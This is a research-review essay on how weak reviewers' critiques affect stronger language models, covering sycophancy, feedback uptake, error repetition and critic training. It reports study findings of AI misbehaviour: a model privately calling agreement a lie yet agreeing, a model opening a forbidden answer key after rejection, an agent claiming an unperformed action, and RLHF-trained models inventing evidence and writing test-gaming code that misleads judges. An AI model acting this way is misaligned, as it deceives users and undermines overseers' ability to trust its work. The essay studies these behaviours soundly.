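| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that a model did not answer correctly at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, which could have biased its own score, although a person who checked 100 of its judgments agreed with 88. Tang and colleagues suggest that the models resisted stereotypes better than false facts because safety training specifically discourages stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches models to hold on to ordinary facts.

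The simulated user had to bring a new argument each time, usually one based on a fallacy, so the models might have been persuaded rather than worn down by pressure. Their written reasoning suggests that persuasion explains only part of the result. When Gemini and DeepSeek gave in to a false claim, their reasoning still contained the correct fact 83% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude. In one conversation, DeepSeek correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, but the user insisted that they weigh the cars. DeepSeek agreed in its twelfth reply. In its reasoning, it had called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of the reply.

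Premise 3 treats recognising a false remark and disregarding it as a single ability. In cases like this one, the model recognises that the remark is false but doesn't disregard it. A developer who reads only the final answer would conclude that the remark had convinced the model, and might try to fix the problem by teaching the model what it already knew.

The type of pressure seemed to matter. The model's position weakened after 44% of the emotional appeals, compared with 22% of plain objections and 20% of faulty logical arguments. But the simulated user chose its tactic each time, and it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. Assigning the tactics at random could settle this. The user was also wrong in every conversation, so a model that never changed its mind would have scored perfectly. The results show how models lose right answers, but not whether the more resistant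 ones would still accept a correction.

Longer exchanges also did more harm in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that can read images. Gemini 3 Flash was sycophantic on about 26% of questions about medical images in single-turn tests and more than 85% in multi-turn tests. A single round of comments and revision is closer to the single-turn tests, but a pipeline that repeats the review until the reviewer is satisfied could be closer to the multi-turn ones.

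Sycophancy scores for newer models do not always measure the same thing. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy in Anthropic's own audit, on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly better than Claude Opus 5's 1.77. The score covers unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or apology, so a model could do well on it and still abandon right answers when a reviewer objects.

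### Blame, praise and repeated rejection

People also do worse after some kinds of negative feedback, which Kluger and DeNisi attribute to the feedback drawing attention to the self. The losses described above don't need that explanation, because a model that takes "your answer is incorrect" as true, or as an order to change something, will lose right answers even if it has no concern for its own worth. By the standards of the human research, that message is also about the work rather than the self.

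Testing whether self-directed feedback has its own effect on a model requires keeping the verdict on an answer the same and varying only the blame or praise. Most of the available evidence concerns the tone of the original question instead. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 questions in five tones and found that GPT-4o answered 80.8% of the very polite versions correctly and 84.8% of the very rude ones, a difference of two questions in 50. Flattery evidently made no difference in a larger test with 570 questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same model scored 88.6% with flattering questions, 88.5% with very polite ones and 88.7% with polite ones.

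*No Universal Courtesy* (Kumar, 2026) found a different result with 22,500 prompts and responses in three languages. Politeness raised the average quality of responses by up to 11% and rudeness lowered it, but the effects varied between languages and models. The quality score included measures such as readability and toxicity, so a rude reply to a rude question could score lower without being less accurate. The closest evidence on the tone of a critique comes from the translation experiment, where positive and negative wording both did worse than neutral wording, but the rewording sometimes changed the criticism itself.

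Repeated rejection produces what looks like distress in some models. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) rejected the answers of nine models over several turns and had another model rate the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached a score of at least 5. One reply included "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Gemini models also showed signs of distress, but the rate was below 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

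The reaction depends on how developers train the model. Before their training as assistants, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models expressed negative emotion about equally often. That training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3% by training Gemma on only 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, with no loss on tests of mathematics and reasoning. This reaction is not the main reason that models abandon right answers, because most model families rarely show it but still abandon them.

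Some of the rejections in that experiment were insults, such as "WRONG! This is pathetic." The models received them only after attempting number puzzles that had no solution. They had no correct answers to abandon, so this part of the experiment can't measure whether an insult does more damage than a plain rejection. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison, or the equivalent one for praise or threats.

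*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rejection affects what Gemma 3 27B does as well as how it writes. The model received either seven plain rejections or seven neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after the rejections and 49% after the neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from the answer key, which it opened 38 percentage points more often.

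A model that breaks rules after repeated rejection resembles a person who cheats out of desperation, and some evidence supports the comparison. Using the model's activations while it worked, Jhaveri and colleagues found that rejection raised internal measures of frustration and desperation, and that higher readings went with more rule-breaking. But when they artificially raised the desperation signal, the model broke the rules slightly less often, as it did after a random change of the same size. They consider this weak evidence because the changes were small. A more ordinary explanation is that seven rejections are evidence that the permitted methods don't work, which gives even a model without feelings a reason to try a forbidden one.

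If rejection harmed a model by taking up its attention, the model should also do worse at an unrelated task afterwards, as a worried person would. Gemma was no worse at finding and correcting arithmetic errors after the rejections than after the neutral replies. This result covers only one task and one model, but it is the most direct evidence on the human theory, and it counts against the idea that blame harms models the way it harms people.

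Training a model to express less frustration at rejection can make it worse at catching errors. When Jhaveri and colleagues trained Gemma to have a joyful personality, it expressed much less frustration, but the share of planted errors it caught fell from 40.5% to 24.5%. Training Gemma on its own correct solutions and on examples of finding and fixing errors also reduced the frustration, and its ability to correct errors stayed the same or improved slightly.

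## Whether the model acts on a correct critique

A model that gives up right answers under pressure often doesn't accept true criticism as readily. Premise 2 of the argument for weak critique requires the model to turn a true remark into a better answer. This takes two steps, because the model has to change its answer and the new answer has to be right. *Uptake*, which measures the first step, is how often a critique changes the next answer, whether for better or worse.

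A model can agree with a critique without acting on it. A model that has counted five nights in the hotel bill could reply, "You're right, it should be four," and still return $660. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models that had just been given an accurate explanation of a mistake two questions: whether they understood it, and whether they would update their view. The models answered yes to each question more than 95% of the time, then often failed to correct the answer. Both questions invite a yes, so the replies are weak evidence that a model has understood.

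People also don't always act on feedback they intend to use. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), 40 of 51 academic reviewers intended to revise their reviews after receiving comments from an AI system, but only 29 did. The feedback people reply to may also differ from the feedback that changes their behaviour. According to *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), surgical trainees were more likely to change what they were doing after timely feedback but less likely to acknowledge it aloud, perhaps because they were too busy to speak.

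### Uptake of true and false critiques

A model that acts on most correct critiques may act on false ones just as often. The difference between the two rates measures how well the model tells correct critiques from false ones, so it is more useful than uptake alone.

Suppose a strong model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A weaker reviewer objects to 8 of the 10 wrong answers and to 20 of the 90 right ones. For simplicity, assume that every change after a correct objection corrects the answer and every change after a mistaken one makes it wrong.

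| Uptake of true critiques | Uptake of false critiques | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Right answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 92.0 |
| 80% | 40% | 6.4 | 8.0 | 88.4 |
| 80% | 10% | 6.4 | 2.0 | 94.4 |

In the first row, review helps. In the second row, the developer has told the model to take the reviewer more seriously, and both rates are 30 points higher. The difference between the rates is still 40 points, so the model distinguishes true from false critiques as well as before, but it now does worse than it did with no review. In the third row, only the uptake of true critiques rises, and accuracy improves.

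Let T be the number of true critiques, F the number of false ones, u the uptake of true critiques, and D the difference between the two rates. Then

change in right answers = T·u − F·(u − D) = F·D − (F − T)·u

A larger difference always helps. For a given difference, higher uptake hurts whenever false critiques outnumber true ones, as they tend to when a strong author makes few errors. If the model instead got half its answers wrong, the same reviewer would raise about 40 true critiques and 11 false ones, and moving from the first row's rates to the second's would increase the gain from about 19 answers to about 28.

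Training can also fail to make a model more selective about which critiques it accepts. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that taught a model to resist persuasion towards wrong answers and accept persuasion towards right ones. Teaching either skill alone made the model overcorrect.

### A precise reviewer that the solver ignores

Yang and colleagues measured how the model responded to both kinds of critique on their 4,181 competition problems, using two review arrangements. In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, a solver writes an answer, and a reviewer either approves it or sends back a critique, which the solver receives in a separate advice field. In the discussion, three copies of the model talk about a shared answer. Any of them can propose a replacement, and all three must approve an answer before submission.

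Every role used the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, so the reviewer was never weaker than the solver. The experiment therefore tests what the model does with a critique, but not what critiques a weaker reviewer would write.

| | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that were true | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| True objections after which the next answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| True objections after which the next answer was right | 5.1% | 28.6% |
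| False objections after which a right answer was lost | 8% | 29% |
| Problems solved within three submissions | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline had the more precise reviewer but solved fewer problems. In one case, its reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one.

The rules of each arrangement explain part of the difference in uptake. A copy that objects during the discussion can propose its own answer, so the answer may change even if the copy that wrote the original remains unconvinced. In that respect, the discussion resembles review-and-rewrite. The discussion also generated about 50% more text than the pipeline, and the extra work may have produced some of the repairs.

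Getting the model to act on a true objection was only part of the problem, because most of the changed answers were also wrong. Dividing the number of repairs by the number of changes gives a success rate of about 15% in the pipeline and 31% in the discussion.

At the rates in the table, the pipeline repairs about 4 answers and loses 1 for every 100 objections, while the discussion repairs 18 and loses 10. The discussion comes out ahead because most of its objections are true. If only a third were true and the other rates stayed the same, the pipeline would lose about 4 more answers than it repaired, and the discussion about 10 more. When the author is strong, an even smaller share of the reviewer's objections may be true, as would happen with GPT-5.4 if nearly all the circuits it reviewed were correct. The pipeline's tendency to ignore criticism would then help protect correct answers.

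Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 835 problems with Gemma 3 27B in place of gpt-oss-120b. True objections changed the next answer 9.2% of the time in the pipeline and 74.2% of the time in the discussion. This time, however, the pipeline solved more problems (65.6%, compared with 58.7% for the discussion), so acting on true critiques more often doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

### Getting the solver to respond

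Yang and colleagues then tried two changes to the pipeline. The first required the solver to begin its reply by acknowledging what the reviewer had noted. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, and uptake of true critiques fell from 33.6% to either 17.5% or 20.0% (the paper gives both figures). The solver could follow the new instruction by adding a sentence of acknowledgment without changing its answer.

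The second change placed the critique in the solver's working context, beside the current answer, instead of in the separate advice field. Accuracy rose to 86.3%, slightly above the ordinary pipeline. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that solvers act more on criticism when they receive it more directly. The evidence is mixed, because uptake was 22.7% or 24.7%, which is higher than with forced acknowledgement but still well below the ordinary pipeline. They suggest the change may have helped the solver earlier, before it produced the wrong answers on which they measured uptake.

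Adding more rounds of review to the pipeline also raised accuracy to 86.3%, but it increased the share of correct answers the solver abandoned after a false objection from 8% to 18%.

### When the feedback is nearly perfect

A solver may have good reason to ignore a reviewer that is sometimes wrong. In *Feedback Friction*, Dongwei Jiang and colleagues tested solvers with feedback that was about as good as a reviewer could give. A model with access to nearly complete correct answers explained each mistake, and the solver tried again, up to ten times. The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the solvers included Claude 3.7 with extended thinking and several large Llama models.

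The Llama models did worst when told only whether they were right, better with explanations they wrote themselves, and best with explanations from a stronger model. But every solver stopped improving before it reached the accuracy it would have had if it had fully used the feedback.

Another model, o4-mini, classified the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten attempts. o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude's resistance to the feedback and at most 31% to faults in the feedback, depending on the test and on whether Claude used extended thinking. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. These shares cover only the unsolved problems, so they don't measure how often Claude resisted feedback overall.

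"Resistance" in this experiment includes any failure to use the feedback properly, even if the solver moves from one wrong answer to another. The finding is therefore compatible with models giving in too easily to disagreement alone, since a model can abandon an answer quickly and still be poor at finding the right one.

Dongwei Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the resistance:

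- **Confidence.** They sampled 50 answers to a question and measured how much the answers varied. Where the answers were nearly all the same, feedback corrected almost none of the errors. Where they varied most, it corrected 40% to 80%.
- **Familiarity.** Models might cling to what they believe about well-known subjects, but the number of Wikipedia page views a subject received did not predict resistance.
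- **Difficulty.** The number of reasoning steps a problem required had little relation to resistance.
- **The question itself.** Different models resisted on different questions, so the cause was not a fixed set of confusing problems.

Only confidence predicted resistance, and that evidence is partly circular. The models had already seen the feedback when they produced the 50 answers used to measure confidence. If a model resists the feedback by repeating its old answer, its answers will vary little, so it may score as confident partly because it resisted.

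If confidence makes a strong model resist critique, it protects the model's right answers from a weak reviewer's false objections, but it also makes the model's most confident errors the hardest for anyone to correct.

Making the models' word choice more random produced more varied answers but little improvement. Excluding answers that had already failed helped more. On multiple-choice questions, this could work by elimination, but accuracy also rose on questions without options. Accuracy still fell short of what the feedback should have made possible.

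### Newer models and simpler corrections

Some recent models act on exact feedback almost perfectly when the correction is simple. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with strict rules, such as using an exact number of words, putting a given word in a certain position, or avoiding certain words. After each draft, a program listed every rule the text still broke. The models could revise up to eight times.

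Average success across the three kinds of task was 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 99.0% for Claude Opus 5, 92.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 74.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B. These figures include cases where the first draft already followed every rule, so they overstate how well the models used feedback.

The experiment tests whether a model can carry out a correction that it has no reason to doubt. A model asked to cut eleven words doesn't have to give up a belief or find a new line of reasoning, as it may when someone corrects its mathematics. The high scores therefore don't show that friction has disappeared in the newest models.

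Many models couldn't revise a draft to a requested length. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from a cut of 10 words to an addition of 20. The larger Qwen3 32B cut too much when asked to shorten a text and added too little when asked to lengthen it. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B's 72.6%. The quality of the first drafts doesn't fully explain these differences. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other models of 9 to 14 billion parameters revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 points higher than the others'.

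Solving a task and using feedback on it are therefore partly separate abilities. Yen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between a model's success in five independent attempts and its success in five attempts with feedback. Even that correlation is inflated, because both measures include a first attempt made without feedback. Premise 2 can fail for a model that is much better than its reviewer at the task but poor at revising.

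### Repeating a mistake after seeing it fail

A record of a mistake can even make the same mistake more likely. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six small models, of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office where they called tools to look up contacts or schedule meetings. A typical agent keeps a transcript of each call it makes and the response. Gumaan added a failed call and its error message to the transcript and measured how the model's probability of writing that call changed:

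corrective gain = log P(failed call, before the failure) − log P(failed call, after the failure)

All six models became more likely to repeat a failed call after an error message, which should have made them less likely to repeat it. Among four possible calls, one of them correct, the probability of the failed call rose on average from 0.06 to 0.54. In a second test, three of the models repaired short Python programs, and the failed program also became more likely.

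To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. This still produced 83% of the original effect. Language models tend to repeat text already in their context, and the presence of the failed call had far more influence than the information that it had failed. Neither a longer error message that named the right argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

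Gumaan also let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks. The table shows how many it solved and how many of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure.

| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed actions that were repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in the transcript | 42% | 31% |
| Kept, with an instruction not to repeat them | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced with a description | 33% | 16% |
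| Deleted along with the error message | 33% | 80% |
| Kept, with software that blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failure led to the most repeats because it returned the model to the situation where it had made the mistake. The model always chose its most likely next word, so it tended to write the same call again. Starting afresh worked better in the chemistry experiment, where answers varied between attempts.

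Fewer repeats didn't mean more solved tasks. The instruction was the only change that clearly raised success, although its effect on repeats could have been chance. Qwen2.5-0.5B often failed for other reasons, such as reporting that it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool.

### Critiques that quote the error

A critique can likewise show a model the text of its error again. "You wrote that 3 May to 7 May is five nights" repeats the mistake, while "Check how you counted the nights" points to it without repeating it. Gumaan tested something similar by having the error message quote the failed call. This second copy roughly doubled the probability that the model would write the call again, a small increase compared with the effect of the first copy.

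In comment-and-revise, the model's own answer is normally already in its context, so rewording the critique could remove only the smaller effect. Removing the larger effect would also require hiding the answer, which the model may need to see to understand its mistake. Nobody has tested whether ordinary critiques that quote an error do worse than critiques that only describe it.

The effect is probably weaker in large models. In the SmolLM2 family, the probability of repeating the failed call was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.48 for the largest. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model can shift that estimate to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan therefore doesn't treat the estimate as a prediction.

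Larger models sometimes repeat themselves. In the writing tasks, failed runs often returned to an exact copy of an earlier draft, and runs that did so were less likely to recover. Haitong Jiang and colleagues removed the earlier conversation, which changed how often models escaped the repetition but did not reliably raise their final success rate. Copying could still be the cause, because the models could still see the current draft.

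Some of the more capable models seem to rarely repeat an answer exactly when they revise it. In the coding tasks that Yen and colleagues used, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its program unchanged in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Counting identical programs would miss cases where a model rewrites its code but keeps the same mistaken idea.

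## Training a stronger model on a weaker reviewer's critiques

A bad critique in a conversation can spoil one answer, but feedback in training can affect everything the model does afterwards. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* to sort methods of improving AI systems with written feedback.

A mistake that a reviewer repeats is more dangerous in training than an isolated one, because one mistaken critique among thousands would make little difference to the trained model. For example, some AI reviewers of circuit designs objected to constructs that the language allows. A model that accepts such an objection in conversation rewrites one circuit, but a model trained on hundreds of them may learn to avoid the construct even where it is the best choice.

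### How critique distillation works

After testing weak critiques in conversation, Jin and colleagues trained models on them. Their method is a form of *distillation*, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the predictions of another (the teacher). Here the teacher is the same strong model as the student, except that it can see a critique. Each round has five steps:

1. The strong model S writes eight answers to each training question x. Call one of them y.
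2. The weak model W writes a critique f of each answer.
3. S reads the critique and writes a revised answer y′.
4. A filter keeps the critique only if it passes two checks. The outcome check requires y′ to be correct, and the relevance check requires f to be relevant and useful as guidance for revising y.
5. S trains to predict, without the critique, what it would have predicted with it.

The updated model then writes new answers with different mistakes, the weak model criticises those, and the cycle repeats.

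The training in step 5 goes through the original answer word by word. At each position t, it compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the next word:

loss = average over kept critiques of Σₜ KL( S(next word | x, y before t) ‖ S(next word | x, f, y before t) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

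KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over the possible next words v

Suppose the model is about to write the number of nights in the hotel bill, where the right number is four. Without a critique, it gives "five" a probability of 0.8 and "four" 0.2. With the critique "Check how you counted the nights", it gives "five" 0.3 and "four" 0.7. The divergence at that word is

0.8 · log(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 · log(0.2 / 0.7) = 0.53

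Training changes only the student, so the loss falls as the student's probability of "four" rises towards 0.7. If the probability of the correct answer rises across many similar questions, the model should count nights correctly without a reminder.

The revised answer serves only to test the critique, and the student never copies it. The student learns to write as though the reviewer had already commented. This is useful when the reviewer's usual objections are sound, but it could also teach the student to avoid drawing unjustified objections.

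### What the filter lets through

The outcome check requires knowing which answers are correct. In the science experiment, the questions come from GPQA, which has an answer key. The supervision is therefore partly reliable, because the key determines which of the weak model's critiques count. A developer with an answer key could also train the stronger model on its own correct answers without a critic, so the critic has to add something more, such as helping the model reach correct answers it rarely finds alone.

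The outcome check also doesn't test whether a critique is true. It keeps any critique after which the revised answer is right, even if the first answer was right too. In the earlier example, a strong model gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and its reviewer objects to 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. If the model acts on half of the true objections and a tenth of the false ones, it corrects 4 wrong answers and leaves 18 right answers unchanged despite false objections. All 22 critiques pass the outcome check, but 18 of them are false, and only the relevance check can remove those.

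A critique could also pass the filter because the second attempt improved for some other reason. Jin and colleagues had the model write its first answers at a temperature of 1.0 and its revisions at 0.6. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, so some revisions may have been right only because the model chose words less randomly. The algorithm keeps each critique that passes in the training set for every later round, so the filter's mistakes continue to affect training.

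### What distillation achieved

Jin and colleagues tried the method on instruction following and science questions. They trained Phi-4 on 2,500 instructions with critiques from Phi-4-mini, which they had first trained on 2,500 other examples. They then tested Phi-4 on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. For science, they trained Qwen3-4B on 129 questions with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on 121 others. The models wrote eight answers to each test question and received no critiques during the test.

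| Test | Measure | Before training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Average accuracy | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| IFEval | At least one of eight answers right | 76.0% | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| Science questions | Average accuracy | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| Science questions | At least one of eight answers right | 70.2% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Average accuracy on IFEval was still 7 points higher at the end of training. Critiques given in conversation had raised Phi-4's accuracy on that test by 10.5 points, so training seems to have kept about two-thirds of the benefit without needing a reviewer afterwards.

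The science results are much less secure. Average accuracy peaked in the sixth of ten rounds and then lost three-quarters of its gain. The share of questions with at least one right answer was highest in the last round, so no single version of the model achieved both headline results. That high was a gain of eight questions out of 121, and the two previous rounds had only matched the starting score. Choosing the best round by its test score also makes the gain look larger than it would be on new questions. Jin and colleagues suggest that scientific reasoning gives a noisier training signal because every step has to be right.

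Neither experiment shows how much the content of the critiques contributed, because the results include no run in which the model trained in the same way on a neutral request to check its answer. This matters most for IFEval, where even critiques chosen because they had done harm raised accuracy in conversation.

Without an answer key, only the relevance check would remain. It tests whether a critique looks useful, so a plausible false objection can pass. When the author is strong, most of a weak reviewer's objections may be false, and the filter would have to reject most of them with little information about which ones were false. A judge could instead compare the original answer with the revised one. This requires no answer key, but its reliability depends on how well the judge can recognise an improvement.

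### Rewarding a critic for the improvement it causes

A developer can also use the same comparison to train the critic, instead of only filtering what it writes. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) reward a critic based on how often its critiques lead to better answers. For each critique, the model that wrote the original answer produces five revisions. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each revision with the original once in each order, and gives the revision 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average score is the critique's *utility*, U.

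The critic then trains towards a new set of probabilities:

new probability of a critique ∝ old probability × exp(U / 0.1)

If revisions after one critique win 80% of the time and revisions after another win 60%, training aims to multiply the ratio of the first critique's probability to the second's by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4.

Yu and colleagues trained five critics of 7 to 13 billion parameters this way, then tested them with LLaMA-3-70B, a larger model not used in the training. GPT-4 compared each of the 70B model's revised answers with the original. The table gives the resulting utility as a percentage.

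| Critic | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 81.5% | 92.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 82.9% | 93.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 79.4% | 89.1% |
| Auto-J-13B | 78.5% | 91.9% |
| UltraCM-13B | 71.4% | 90.3% |

When LLaMA-3-70B revised its answers without any critique, the figure was 87.5%. Every untrained critic therefore led to worse revisions than no critique at all, and every trained critic led to better ones. This is some of the best evidence that a weak critic can learn to help a much stronger model.

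These results measure GPT-4's preferences, not correctness. Yu and colleagues also report accuracy on ten benchmarks, but only for the five answering models combined, four of which are weaker than LLaMA-3-70B. Accuracy on school mathematics was 64.3% with the trained LLaMA-2-7B critic and 54.4% for revision without a critique. Accuracy was also higher with the trained critic on eight of the other nine benchmarks. The exception was GPQA Diamond, the hardest science test, where accuracy was 28.8% with the trained critic and 29.6% for revision without a critique.

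The judge did not have to be very accurate. Yu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B as a critic with several judges and compared the critics' utility across all the answering models. An untrained critic scored 75.8%. Training with the usual judge, which is right on 86% of a standard set of comparisons, raised this to 84.3%. With LLaMA-3-8B itself as the judge, at 70% accuracy, the critic still reached 82.6%. A judge barely better than chance, at 54%, raised the score only to 77.5%. A weak model may therefore supply most of the training signal without an answer key, at least on tasks where it recognises the better answer well over half the time.

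Rewarding critiques for looking good is less effective. For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained critics on the judge's preferences between the critiques themselves. Those critics often gave fuller analyses but vaguer or less practical advice. In one case, the critic recommended citing academic studies, and the model invented some. With LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-70B, these critics did no better than before training.

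### Correct verdicts and useful advice

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between judging an answer and helping correct it. They first trained a critic to imitate critiques with correct verdicts. On problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, its verdicts on answers from Qwen2.5-14B were right 80.6% of the time, compared with 51.8% when Qwen judged its own answers. Yet accuracy after revision was 15.0% with the trained critic's critiques and 14.5% with Qwen's own. Many of the trained critic's verdicts rested on poor reasoning, and its suggestions were often vague.

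They then trained the critic with two rewards:

reward = V + λ · R

V is 1 if the critic's verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. R is the share of eight revisions that are correct, but it counts only when the original answer was wrong and the critic said so. λ is the weight on R. A critic that rejects a right answer therefore gets no reward, even if the model ignores the objection. Jin and colleagues' outcome check can still reward the critic in that case.

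After this training, revision raised Qwen's accuracy from 14.4% to 21.2%. Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct verdicts, since a critic trained for the same amount with only that reward raised accuracy to 19.6%. Both rewards depend on the true answers, so this method can't train a critic on problems whose answers nobody knows.

In the test with stronger models, a 14-billion-parameter critic examined up to 64 answers per problem from larger models and discarded those it judged wrong, and the final answer was chosen by a vote among the rest. With 32 answers from QwQ-32B, this raised accuracy by 1.5 points over an ordinary majority vote and by 1.1 points over letting QwQ discard its own answers. The test shows that the critic could recognise some of the larger models' mistakes, but not whether its advice would have helped them, because they never revised their answers.

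### Critics fitted to one model

A critic can also adapt to the model that will read its critiques. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* describes a method for doing this in creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. A judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, the first draft, the critique and the revision together. It checks whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the model followed the critique, and whether that part of the text improved. It gives a score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.

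The paper includes the controls that are missing from Jin and colleagues' training experiments. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts for a writing test, WritingBench, under several conditions:

| What Qwen3-8B received | Score after revision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on a different draft | 72.88 | +0.55 |
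| A critique from gpt-oss-120B | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| The trained critic's comments on this draft | 75.11 | +2.78 |

About a third of the trained critic's improvement would have come from a second pass alone. The rest depended on the critique's content, because the same critic's comments on another draft were less useful than no critique. The trained critic had 8 billion parameters but did better than a critic 15 times its size. However, that larger model had supplied the training rewards, so the small critic learned from a much stronger supervisor.

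Qwen3-8B then trained to prefer each of its successful revisions to the original draft. After three rounds in which the critic and Qwen took turns training, Qwen's score without a critique rose from 72.33 to 76.72. A single stage with the same amount of training data in total raised it to 75.96. People who compared 50 pairs of texts preferred the version from alternating training in 36 cases and the other version in 5.

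The critic and the trained model were the same size, so these gains don't show what a weaker critic could do. A more relevant test used critics fitted to Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B to produce training data for the stronger Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B gained 2.3 points with the first critic and 2.8 with the second, compared with 3.6 with the critic fitted to it. A critic can therefore remain useful as the model it reviews improves, but it loses some value unless it keeps adapting.

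### A weaker teacher with the right answers

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use critiques to help a model solve problems it keeps failing. Ordinary training by reward compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. When all the answers are wrong, they receive the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Critique-GRPO adds revised answers in these cases, so that there may be a right answer to reinforce.

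In one experiment, a weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, wrote the revisions used to train Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy across eight tests rose from 53.2% to 65.6%. Training without any critiques raised it to 63.8%, so the weaker model's contribution was 1.8 points of the 12.4-point gain.

This contribution doesn't come from weak critique, because a fixed rule generated the critiques. Each critique stated that the solution was incorrect and gave the true answer, so the weaker model only had to find a solution that reached that answer. Qwen3-8B did slightly better, at 66.3%, when it wrote its own revisions from the same kind of critique.

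The advantage over training without critiques is also uneven. About 70% of the average gain comes from a 10-point gain on the 2024 AIME, which is only three more right answers out of 30. On three of the other mathematics tests, accuracy was slightly lower with the weaker teacher. The experiment shows that a weak model can help train a stronger one if the weak model has the right answers, but a weaker reviewer of difficult work usually doesn't have them.

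### Learning to please the reviewer

When a model is rewarded for a reviewer's approval, it can earn more reward by doing the task better or by learning what makes work look good to the reviewer. If the reward depends on an answer key instead, a wrong answer earns nothing even if it satisfies the reviewer. Learning to satisfy the reviewer differs from giving in to an objection in conversation, because the model may change its work before anyone objects.

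*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that ordinary training can have this effect. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well on a measure that imitates people's ratings. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People judged the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

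Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. On questions about the passages, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

The trained models had become better at hiding their mistakes, although nobody had intended this. The question-answering model selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the few simple tests that people tended to write. It learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed others, and its code became harder to read. A detection method that almost perfectly recognised a model deliberately trained to write faulty code did no better than chance on these models.

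These models were small by current standards, and the judges had little time and gave ratings rather than critiques. But a weak reviewer's critiques could have a similar effect if they keep covering the mistakes the reviewer knows how to find. A model trained on them might make fewer of those mistakes but just as many of the ones the reviewer misses, so the reviewer might approve more work that still contains mistakes.

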